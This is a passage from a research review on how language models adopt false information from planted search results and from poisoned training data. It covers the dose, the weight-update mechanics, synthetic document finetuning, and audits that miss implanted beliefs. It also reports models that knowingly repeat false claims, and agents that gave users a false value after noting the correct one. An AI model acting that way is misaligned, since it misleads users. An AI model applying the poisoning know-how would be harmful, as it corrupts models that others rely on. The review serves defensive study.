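| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4% | 46.4% | 6.4% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4% | 28.7% | 20.1% | 61.4% |

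Chen and colleagues inserted their pages into each agent's first search, and nearly every agent received them, so the difference between an adoption rate and an attack success rate probably explains little of the gap. Averaging over weak attacks explains more. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their strongest attack worked as often as a plausible false answer did in the other study, but for GPT-5.4-mini the gap remains very large.

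Yang and colleagues altered every passage that bore on the answer, while Chen and colleagues left at least seven of the ten results alone. The forced searches by Dong and colleagues suggest that the share of false evidence matters. It can't be the whole explanation, because a single planted page among six was often enough to mislead the model in their tests, at least with older models and selected cases. Genuine pages also provide less protection against an invented product than against a false fact. A page that names the current chancellor contradicts one that says Olaf Scholz still holds the office, but a review of well-known password managers doesn't contradict a page about an invented one.

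Agents may be more likely to pass on a false fact than to recommend an unfamiliar product. A factual question usually has one right answer, which an agent looks for in the search results. A request for a recommendation has many acceptable answers, so an agent can ignore an unfamiliar product and still be helpful. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 adopted misinformation more than twice as often as it recommended advertised products, even though both kinds of case had one planted page among six results. The average gap across all models was only about 8 percentage points, and the researchers had filtered the two sets of cases separately, so they may not be directly comparable. The skill test by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this pattern. GPT-5.4-mini faced three planted pages and an invented name in both of their tests, but its failure rate rose from 2% in the other test to 94%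 in the skill test, where it probably had no familiar product to offer.

**Old values and invented names.** The type of false answer is the only one of these differences that either study tested on its own. Yang and colleagues changed only the false answer, keeping the questions and search design the same. Average adoption fell from 68.0% to 36.9% when the answer was an invented name or an extreme number, and for GPT-5.4-mini it fell from 72.0% to 21.7%. Plausibility could therefore account for much of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the extreme values included dates such as the year 54543, which are easier to reject than a believable brand name.

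These causes may also work together. GPT-5.4-mini gave up 66.0% of the facts it knew in one study and almost never recommended an invented product in the other, so it doesn't consistently favor either its memory or its search results. It may rely on memory when the results disagree, and adopt a false answer when they all support it.

A single experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would take the same models and vary three things independently:

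- **The evidence:** one false result out of ten, three, or all ten.
- **The request:** a factual question or a request for a recommendation.
- **The false answer:** a real but wrong or outdated one, or an invented one that sounds believable.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. If GPT-5.4-mini still adopted outdated facts in most cases when only three of the ten results were false, the share of false evidence could not explain its low adoption rate in the study by Chen and colleagues. If adoption fell to a few per cent, the share of false evidence would be the main reason for that low rate, and the 72.0% would apply only to searches that return no true answer.

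The researchers would also need to record each model's unaided answer and its confidence, so that they could compare questions on which the models had similar knowledge. For recommendations, they could ask which products the model already knew. They could also run a matched control, replacing the invented product with a real but little-known one, to see whether a resistant model was detecting false pages or rejecting everything unfamiliar.

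The experiment would have to be larger than the one by Chen and colleagues. With 44 requests per condition, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55%, researchers would need about 390 questions per condition, or fewer if they used the same questions in several conditions.

Parts of this design already exist. Yang and colleagues built sets of five search results, with one giving the false answer and four giving the true one, but used them only to train models to resist false answers. Chen and colleagues propose a larger test of skills that would vary the amount of evidence and the familiarity of the brand separately.

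## Which facts can false training data overwrite?

A model that finds a false page in its search results can still answer from other pages or from memory. If the same page is in its training data, training changes the weights to make the page's words more likely, whether or not they are true.

### What one false sentence does to the weights

The chip maker Nvidia dates from 1993. Suppose a training text gives the year as 1990. When the model reaches the date, training changes its score for each possible year by roughly these amounts:

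- for the year in the text, η(1 − p)
- for every other year, −ηp

Here p is the model's probability for that year, and η sets the step size. If p is 99% for 1993, the score of 1993 falls by 0.99η and the score of 1990 rises by almost η. Training on a date that already had a high probability would have changed the scores very little.

A model can therefore learn a false sentence even when the sentence is surprising. Under the odds rule for reading, a confident reader discounts a false claim. Ordinary training doesn't discount claims this way, and it changes the scores most when the model is most confident that the text is wrong.

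A fact takes longer to overwrite when the model is confident in it, because the answers' scores start further apart. Suppose there are only two possible answers, η is 0.1 and every text on the subject is false.

| Probability of the true answer at the start | False texts needed to make the false answer more likely |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4 |
| 90% | 16 |
| 99% | 28 |
| 99.99% | 51 |

The numbers would differ for a real model, but the proportions are informative. Cutting the model's doubt to a tenth adds only about 12 to the number of texts needed. A model that knows nothing about a firm such as Tarnbrook Valves has no true answer to displace, so very few texts should be enough.

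Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, describe the same process inside one layer of the network. They treat part of the layer as a lookup table, a matrix W that turns a key k (say, Nvidia's founding date) into a value v that steers the model towards an answer. Training on a false value v reduces the squared error ½‖v − Wk‖². One step of size γ changes the matrix by

δW = γ(v − Wk)kᵀ

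which changes the output for the same key by

δW k = γ‖k‖²(v − Wk)

The term in brackets is the gap between the false value and the layer's current output, so each repetition of the false claim closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction is 1%, 100 repetitions close 63% of the original gap and 200 close 87%.

### Why consistent errors do more damage than random ones

If the false texts disagree with one another, their changes point in different directions. Peng and colleagues conclude that random errors average out to about zero:

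E[γ‖kᵢ‖²(vᵢ − Wkᵢ)] ≈ 0

This holds for a single fact only if the false values average out to the layer's current output. Otherwise, random errors still move the model away from the truth, but not towards any one falsehood. If 200 texts each give a different wrong founding year for Nvidia, all of them lower the score of 1993, but only one text raises the score of each wrong year.

Their experiments support this narrower version. They compared texts that all contained the same error with texts that had random errors in several places. With 99 parts of clean text to one part of false text, the consistent errors raised the error rate 32.8% more than the random errors did for well-known topics, and 65.4% more for obscure ones. The random errors therefore raised it about 75% as much as the consistent errors for well-known topics and 60% as much for obscure ones. Error rates don't show how much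 better consistent errors are at making a model adopt a particular falsehood.

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence that consistent changes add up in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*. They trained a model on ten presentations of an invented fact, then on ten more, and compared the directions in which the weights moved. The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The changes from the invented fact and those from the model's ordinary training had a similarity of only 0.003, so ordinary training did little to reverse what the invented fact had changed.

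Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign half of the probability to the correct solution and divide the other half among all the possible wrong ones. The largest model in the main test, with 86 million parameters, modestly favored the correct solution when the errors were random, assigning it 59.0%. It did not favor the correct solution when the errors all followed one false rule, assigning it 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length.

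Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one is a common way to measure this preference, and it makes the preference look much stronger. With random errors, the same model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of these pairs. But each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average, so even a model with no preference for the truth would usually give each of them less probability than the correct one. Krestnikov also found an exception to the main result, in which another consistent rule, corrupting only the first multiplication in a calculation, left the correct solution with 55.6%.

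The wording of false documents also matters less than their consistency. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used Claude to revise synthetic documents that were full of contradictions, vague statements and unfilled placeholders. Documents implanted a false fact much better when they agreed with one overall account and stated the fact directly. Making them more realistic helped much less, and the apparent credibility of the source had little effect. However, authority cues made a large difference for retrieved documents in *One Shot Dominance*.

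### Well-known and obscure topics

Peng and colleagues used ten pairs of topics to test whether obscure facts are easier to overwrite. Each pair matched a popular topic with an obscure one from the same field, as measured by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. Nvidia, for instance, was paired with Lattice Semiconductor, a smaller chip maker. The researchers took genuine texts and changed one detail in each, such as a date, place or name. They then rewrote the altered texts at different lengths and turned them into questions and answers.

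They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these examples with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. After 200 false examples, the error rate on the altered details had risen by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. (The 54.6% in the paper's abstract is a relative difference between the two groups.) About 40% fewer false examples caused the same damage on obscure topics. These topics also remained more vulnerable when clean text made up 98% or 99% of the training data, although the damage was smaller.

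The attack would have been hard to detect with general tests. After the model was trained on 250 false examples about well-known topics, its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, had fallen only from 68.3 to 67.1. People also had trouble spotting the changes; 200 participants correctly told genuine facts from altered ones only 44% of the time.

Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores a frequently repeated fact in several places, so some copies survive when training damages others. To test this idea, they compared models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with models of 70 to 72 billion. The rise in errors was larger in the smaller models, by 37.2% for well-known topics and 63.6% for obscure ones.

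Compressed models were also more vulnerable than the originals. Developers compress a model by pruning, which removes some of its parts, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate it. The rise in errors was 17.6% larger in compressed models for well-known topics and 25.5% larger for obscure ones. This result fits the idea of spare copies, but compression can also lower a model's confidence in its facts. The researchers did not compare models with equal confidence in the facts under attack, so they can't separate the two explanations.

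The study also has no matched control, so some of the errors could come from the training itself, which might disturb obscure facts more than familiar ones. However, when false texts raised errors about Nvidia by about 42 points, errors about unrelated topics rose by only roughly 4, and errors about AMD, a rival chip maker, rose by about 15.

The lookup-table account explains why AMD suffered more. If another fact has the key k′, the change to the matrix alters its output by

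δW k′ = γ(k · k′)(v − Wk)

so the damage is greater where the two keys overlap. Peng and colleagues found more overlap between well-known topics in the same field. Errors about topics related to an obscure target rose by less than 7.5 points, even when errors about the target itself rose by 65.

### From one false text in ten to all of them

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues trained models through continual pre-training instead of on questions and answers. They chose 52 facts and gave each a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France or "ball" for a hockey puck. They wrote the claims in five styles, from social media posts to academic prose, and trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

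| Share of training texts that were false | Share of questions on which models favoured the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% and 100% | above 55% |

These figures are from the February 2026 revision. The rates were higher in the first version, from 2025, at 21% to 28% for the lowest share and 79% to 91% for the two highest. The trend is the same in both versions, but the exact rates are uncertain. At the lowest share, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer 8% of the time, the correct answer 64% of the time, and an answer matching neither 28% of the time.

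Answers often flipped abruptly from one saved version of a model to the next, but the weights may have changed gradually. In the two-answer example above, a true answer that starts with a probability of 99.99% is still at 99% after 23 false texts and about 90% after 35, but falls below 50% within the next 16. A researcher who looked only at the model's answers would see no change for most of the training, then a sudden reversal. Churina and colleagues also saved the models only at intervals, so they could not identify the exact step at which an answer changed.

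**Where in the network the answer changes.** Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average difference stayed close to zero in the middle layers, then fell sharply in the last ten or so. At the final layer it was −1.5 when half the training texts were false, −4.5 at 90% and −7.3 at 100%. With 10% false text, it stayed positive.

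They infer that the model still retrieves the true answer in its early layers but loses it near the end. The evidence for the loss is better than the evidence for the early retrieval. In the middle layers, the true answer's average lead over the false one is near zero, which doesn't show a preference for the truth. In their main example, about the fastest animal, the true answer "cheetah" led "tiger" by 18 before the first layer. But the state measured there depends only on the prompt's last token, because no layer has yet brought in information from the rest of the question. The lead therefore can't show that the model remembered anything about cheetahs.

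The poisoned models also did worse on a test of general ability, but most of the drop seems to come from this kind of training, whether or not the text is true. The test, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 52.9% to between 36.7% and 40.8%. Churina and colleagues blame the falsehoods, but their control model, trained only on clean text, lost 15 to 17 points by the later stages, about as much as the poisoned models.

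### Why the studies disagree about common facts

Churina and colleagues conclude that common, concrete facts shift more easily than specialised ones, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found. The answers that shifted most included the fastest animal and the golf term for one under par. The most resistant answers included the name for a doctor who operates on people and the year of a deadly influenza epidemic.

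A third study, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seems to support the view that common facts are more fragile. The researchers built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and trained four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false versions of some of them. They then asked each model about other facts in the network that it had answered correctly before this training. All four models got popular facts wrong more often than unpopular ones.

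| Study | Facts compared | What the researchers measured | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Ten pairs of topics, ranked by searches and page views | Rise in errors on the altered detail | Obscure topics |
| Churina and colleagues | 52 general-knowledge questions, with no measure of how common each fact is | Final preference between the true and the planted answer | Common, concrete facts |
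| Zhang and colleagues | Facts ranked by how many others lead to the same answer | Correct answers to other questions that became wrong | Facts with popular answers |

The choice of facts probably explains much of the conflict. Most of the questions in *Layer of Truth* come from a list of widely known facts, so few are obscure. "Surgeon", one of the resistant answers, is surely a more common word than "birdie", one of the vulnerable ones. The study shows that some familiar facts shift more than others, but it doesn't test whether differences in familiarity are the cause.

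The comparison is also difficult because Churina and colleagues ranked questions by the log-likelihood difference after training, not by how much training changed it. A fact that goes from +3 to −2 looks more vulnerable than one that goes from +12 to +1, although the second changed more than twice as much. The false answers may also have differed in plausibility.

Peng and colleagues subtract each topic's original error rate, so starting accuracy affects their results differently. Suppose the model was wrong 10% of the time about well-known topics and 30% of the time about obscure ones. If the attack corrected none of those errors, rises of 34.9 and 53.6 points in the error rate would mean that it turned 39% of the correct answers about well-known topics wrong, and 77% of those about obscure topics. The true gap could therefore be wider than the published one. But the model may also have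 been less confident in its correct answers about obscure topics, which could explain the gap even if well-known facts have no spare copies.

The two studies also trained their models differently. Peng and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on direct questions and answers, while Churina and colleagues trained models to predict running text. In most of their runs, Churina and colleagues also mixed the false texts with clean ones. Neither study tried both methods on the same facts.

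Zhang and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with the others because they concern damage to facts that nobody targeted. A fact can be hard to overwrite directly and still be damaged when training changes facts near it. Peng and colleagues also found that damage spreads more easily between well-known topics. Zhang and colleagues do state that popular facts are easier to change directly, but the results they give for this claim again concern facts near the one they changed.

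They also use "popular" in an unusual way, calling a fact popular when many facts in the network lead to the same answer. "London" is a popular answer, so the birthplace of a little-known Londoner counts as a popular fact. A model might get such a question right by guessing a likely city, and a guess should be easier to change than a memory. This could explain part of their result, although they did not test it. About 36% of all previously correct answers became wrong, but some of these may have changed only in wording, because the grading required an exact match with an accepted name.

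Peng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of the three on the narrower question of which facts an attacker can overwrite directly, although their sample of ten pairs is small. They measured how well known each topic was and tested the altered details themselves.

A decisive test would need a model with public training data, so that researchers could count how often each fact appears. They would choose common and rare facts that the model states correctly and with equal confidence, and match the false answers for plausibility and length. They would train the model on the same number of false texts for each fact, and give each fact a matched control. They would then measure the change in the log-likelihood difference and how often the model gives the planted answer to an open question.

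If rare facts were still overwritten sooner than common ones when the model was equally confident in both, that would support the idea of spare copies. If the difference disappeared, frequency would matter only because it makes a model more confident. Repeating the test with both training methods would show whether the result depends on the method.

### Surprising facts and unrelated answers

A false statement can also change answers to questions it has nothing to do with. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2025), using a set of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish. Each text ends in one of 12 keywords, all colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts range from plain facts to random words. One associates joy with the colour vermilion.

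The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, mixed in with its ordinary training, and then gave it unrelated prompts on the same theme. After learning the text about joy, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. They call this effect priming and measure it as the average rise in the keyword's probability across the unrelated prompts:

S_prime = E[P_after(keyword | unrelated prompt) / P_before(keyword | unrelated prompt)]

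A similar ratio, calculated on the original text, measures how well the model memorised it.

Of eight properties that the researchers measured before training, the keyword's probability in its text best predicted priming. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread to other answers, while more predictable ones hardly did. This pattern appeared in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. It also appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart.

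The pattern also held when the researchers compared the 110 texts that shared a keyword. The unrelated prompts and their starting probabilities were identical for those texts, so the pattern isn't merely a result of dividing by small numbers. To test whether surprise causes the spread, the researchers rewrote 48 of the texts that had primed most, adding intermediate ideas that made the keyword easier to predict. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original statement.

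A likely explanation is that learning a less probable word requires a larger change to the weights, and some of that change may affect other prompts. For example, raising a word's probability to near certainty takes a much larger change from 0.001% than from 10%. Sun and colleagues found that texts PaLM 2 memorised more strongly caused more priming. But they found no such link in Gemma or Llama, and they write that they still don't know the mechanism.

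Low probability was a much weaker predictor of priming when the texts were in a model's context instead of its training data. The finding therefore applies mainly to false training data, not to false search results.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues studied how long models retain false training data. They invented five absurd claims, including that mammals came from Uranus in a space toilet 79 million years ago, and wrote about 200 versions of each. For comparison, they wrote ordinary paragraphs with the same keywords and versions with the words in random order.

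A model trained on the absurd facts could still predict many of the keywords 10,000 steps after they last appeared in its training data. Even ten presentations had a lasting effect. The number 79 also turned up in answers about how fast mammals run. These results are about completing memorised passages, and findings from five absurd stories may not apply to believable falsehoods.

The model forgot both the ordinary and the scrambled paragraphs sooner than it forgot the absurd facts. The scrambled text was presumably at least as improbable to the model at first, so a low initial probability alone doesn't make a memory last.

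## Does a model that repeats a planted falsehood also act on it?

*Layer of Truth* and most other studies of false training data judge an attack by asking the model about the altered fact. But people also ask models to write briefings, fix code and recommend decisions, and a false fact can affect that work without anyone asking about it. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model's answer to a direct question about the fact predicts its behavior on such tasks.

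### From a false capital to a wrong choice

They gave eight models 1,000 statements naming a false capital for each chosen country, such as Berlin for France, and compared these models with matched controls. Each model played a guessing game with a board of eight cities: the true capital, the planted one and six others. Without seeing the board, the model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picked the city that best fit the seven answers, so only the model's answers could change the choice.

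To cancel any general preference for answering "true", Tian and Rizoiu also asked about the four cities that each question left out. For a group of cities S, let

ℓ(S) = log p("true") − log p("false")

An answer counts as yes if ℓ is at least as high for the named group as for the other four cities. For any two cities on the board, exactly four of the seven questions name one and not the other, so the rule can correct one wrong answer. It ranks Berlin above Paris only if at least three of those four answers favour Berlin, or if two do and the tie-break selects Berlin.

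| Model | Preferred the false capital in direct tests | Chose it in the game: control | Chose it in the game: poisoned | Correct in the game: control | Correct in the game: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
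| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but in the game they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls. Correct choices fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and in seven of the eight models they fell by more than false choices rose. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, a third city can match the whole set best, so training on one falsehood can cause an error that looks unrelated to it.

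The game's error correction explains only part of the gap. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital on 42.4% of boards, against 27% to 29% for its controls. The direct test's two-option format doesn't explain it, because the same model still picked the false capital 94.5% of the time from a list of eight.

A more likely cause is that models had to complete sentences much like those in the training text in the direct tests, but not in the game. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu asked for the currency or continent of a country's capital. A poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained three times, gave the planted city's currency or continent in 1 of 231 answers. That count rose to 63 when the model was told to name the capital first. Models that write out their reasoning may therefore be more likely to base a conclusion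 on a false fact, though nobody has shown this for larger models with this test.

The direct test also missed some effects. With 500 false statements per fact, two small Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model's choice changed from the true capital to the planted one, and for 12 of 18 such games in the larger model. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about 3 games at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger. Passing the direct test was thus of little use in predicting whether the poisoning had affected decisions about a fact.

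The exposure was heavy, with false statements making up about 35% of the training text for the two smallest models. The game also differs from ordinary action, because the choice is set by a rule. It mainly tests whether a falsehood carries over to a question in a different form.

### The story outlasts the number

Tian and Rizoiu used a real rumour as a more natural case. In January 2020, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson during the bushfires. Police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

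The researchers trained a Qwen model, which their appendix lists at 1.5 billion parameters, on text in which 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the total. For the control models, they replaced each false passage with a corrected version or neutral text. Each model then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

After training on the false posts, 15 of the model's 36 answers said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected training and 1 of 36 after neutral training. In all three runs, the model trained on the false posts made the claim more often than either control. If the training made no difference, this would happen about once in 27 times (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓). Thirteen of the 15 answers were replies to requests that didn't mention arson.

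Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure 183. The other 8 gave different figures, such as 13, 18 or 133, so an auditor searching for "183" would have missed them.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the story. Passages that described arrests for arson led the models to claim such arrests in 58.3% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that described criminal charges never led to that claim, but when they gave 183, the false number still appeared in 41.7% of answers.

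Models trained on the posts also repeated the false number less often as training continued, but their decisions did not improve. When asked how many people police had charged, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and 3 of 48 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu checked each reply against two thresholds, 50 and 100. The true figure is below both, but the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Fifteen of the 22 replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds. However, the neutral models, which had not seen the posts, were wrong in 68 of 96 cases, so the rumour accounts for only some of these errors.

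### Planting a detailed account

Larger models can learn a falsehood well enough to use it when doing tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers planted false claims through synthetic document finetuning. They described a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences. They then had a language model turn the description into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the target model on them. For their main tests, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts for each claim.

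Researchers judged how deeply a model held a false claim by whether it used the claim in related work, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true ones. One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models would use it, the researchers asked them for smart-oven code, safety procedures for commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 false claims, the trained models usually applied the claims in tasks of this kind, except when the claims were obviously false. A persuasive prompt had a similar effect, but editing individual facts in the weights did not.

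The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false, asking them to find errors in text that agreed with the claim, and having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it for four turns. Models trained on the claim mostly held to it, while models given it in a prompt often gave it up. Asking a trained Qwen model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

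Claims that contradict basic world knowledge were the main exception. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Believe It or Not* also found that a claim's initial plausibility predicted how well training planted it. The probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before this training accounted for about 60% of the variation on most measures. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

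For the internal test, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. These probes usually classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then made the test harder by planting 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model and training probes to find the false ones. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the training cutoff and three of five plausible ones about earlier events. The Tarnbrook bankruptcy resembles the claims they missed, because nothing the model knows contradicts it.

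These models probably used the claim more than those in the guessing game partly because their training text was more varied. When *Believe It or Not* replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of one description, models answered direct questions about equally well but used the claim much less in indirect tasks. Tian and Rizoiu trained their small Qwen models on only five sentence patterns. The models also differed greatly in size, and no experiment has varied both text variety and model size together.

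Training on varied documents doesn't always make a model act on a planted fact it can repeat. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe models that recalled a planted fact when asked but ignored it in their reasoning and actions. They worked mainly with open models of about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Recall during tasks improved when the documents described situations close to the test. For example, a document about regulators' general preference for cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrites a particular kind of program, while a document about that kind of program would affect it. The paper reports practical experience and gives no measured rates.

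### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

If a model accepted a planted claim as true, we would expect its view of the consequences to change too. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its author used a probe that subtracts the average activity for false statements, μ_F, from the average for true ones, μ_T. The score for a new statement with activity *a* is

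score = σ((μ_T − μ_F) · a)

where σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average change in this score after training on each false claim.

| Planted claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: its likely consequences | 8B: the claim | 8B: its likely consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
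| Mathematical results depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The consequences became more credible in all three experiments with the smaller model, but in only one experiment with the larger model. Each average covers just 20 statements, so the smallest changes may be noise. The dwarf-planet claim scored 0.94 and 0.85 before training, although the study treated it as an obvious falsehood. Either the claim was already plausible to the models, or the probe measures something other than belief.

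Training on falsehoods also brought the scores of ordinary true and false statements closer together. In the larger model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The evidence that false content caused this drop is mixed. The gap stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on two sets of ordinary conversations, but fell to 0.75 after training on mathematics problems. Training on matched true documents in the same style would show how much of the drop came from the falsehoods.

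In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B on thousands of documents about a single false claim also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a fictional river. Its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

**Whether strong priors protect a belief.** The forum study also reports that statements with scores near 0 or 1 changed more than those near 0.5. The correlation between starting score and change was −0.67 for likely consequences and −0.39 for their negations. Some of this could be a statistical artefact, because the starting score is part of the calculation of the change. If scores before and after training have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, the correlation between starting score and change is

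−√((1 − r)/2)

This gives −0.71 when the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, and −0.5 when *r* is 0.5. Statements on unrelated subjects showed no such trend, which suggests that noise is not the whole explanation.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the finding in *Believe It or Not* that implausible claims are harder to plant. The forum study's result is about statements near the planted claim, and the study tested only three planted claims, so it can't establish whether a strong prior protects a fact that an attacker targets directly.

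### Knowing a claim is false and going along with it

The opposite failure also occurs when a model knows the truth but uses a falsehood, as with the agents that wrote down a correct value in their reasoning and then gave the user a false one. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failure in routine requests that each contained one of 300 false claims. They first gave each claim to a model on its own, then placed it in a task that specified a role, an output format and a limit on what to include.

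GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 false claims when they were presented alone, but went along with 259 of those 289 (89.6%) when they appeared in a task. The equivalent share was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, and it exceeded 80% for four of the eight models. Claude corrected 99.0% of the claims on their own, so missing knowledge can't explain its failures in tasks.

The rates may say little about a single ordinary request. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so some models may simply have obeyed it. Each claim also had up to ten versions of the task, and the researchers report how many tries it took to make a model comply. If one failure in ten tries was enough to count, a model that went along with a claim only 20% of the time would have a measured rate of

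1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Chen, Lin and colleagues argue that the models still register the error internally. In Qwen3.5-9B, the activity at the false words was nearly identical with and without the task, and the words were about equally surprising to the model. That evidence is indirect, since true words can also be surprising. The stronger evidence is that adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. They calculated the pattern from the difference between cases in which the model corrected claims and cases in which it didn't, and it contained no facts about the particular claims.

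### What "belief" means, and what a direct question misses

These results make it hard to treat belief as something a model either has or lacks. The Llama model used the inverse cube law in calculations but rejected it under criticism, and the small Qwen models named Berlin as France's capital but usually didn't rely on that answer in the game. Saying that a model believes a claim is therefore incomplete without describing the test. The word "belief" is much better justified when a claim passes tests of use, challenge and internal activity than when the model only repeats it.

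Training against one of these tests can also make it uninformative. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as true, then rewarded it for using the statement without mentioning its source. Its measured belief rate rose, but they acknowledge that it may only have learned not to mention the source. They then decoded its internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong", which were common when the original model read a false statement but rare when the trained model did. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, though a model could represent doubt in ways this count misses.

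An auditor who relies on a direct question can therefore overestimate the effect of false training or miss it. An audit of the bushfire models would need to ask for the number of arrests, and also request full accounts of the event and check the claims about the arrests in them.

Direct questions can be just as misleading after a model is corrected. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements about capitals with false ones, then trained the poisoned Qwen models on the truth. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct tests, but chose correctly in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Before the correction, they had chosen correctly in 81% to 94% of games. Unpoisoned models that received the same correction scored 88.4%.

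The corrected models chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so they had not gone back to it. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, so they seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question. Accuracy fell much less, from 88.8% to 82.7%, when the original training had included true statements alongside the false ones. In Llama and Gemma, the same kind of correction also damaged unpoisoned models. The severe loss may therefore be specific to one small model and one way of training it, but a direct question about France would not have revealed the loss.

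## How much false training data is enough, and does a larger model resist it?

The models that learned a falsehood well enough to act on it were trained on a large amount of text containing it, but someone who posts false pages on the web could supply only a tiny part of a model's training data.

Researchers describe the dose either as a number of false documents or as a share of the training text. A simple formula links the two:

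N = εD/L

The number of false documents is N = εD/L, where ε is their share of the text, D is the length of the whole text in tokens, and L is the average length of a false document in tokens. At a share of 0.001% and 600 tokens per document, N is about 1,700 for a training set of 100 billion tokens and 250,000 for one of 15 trillion. An attack that needs a fixed share of the text becomes harder as training sets grow. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set doesn't protect the model and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

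### Medical misinformation

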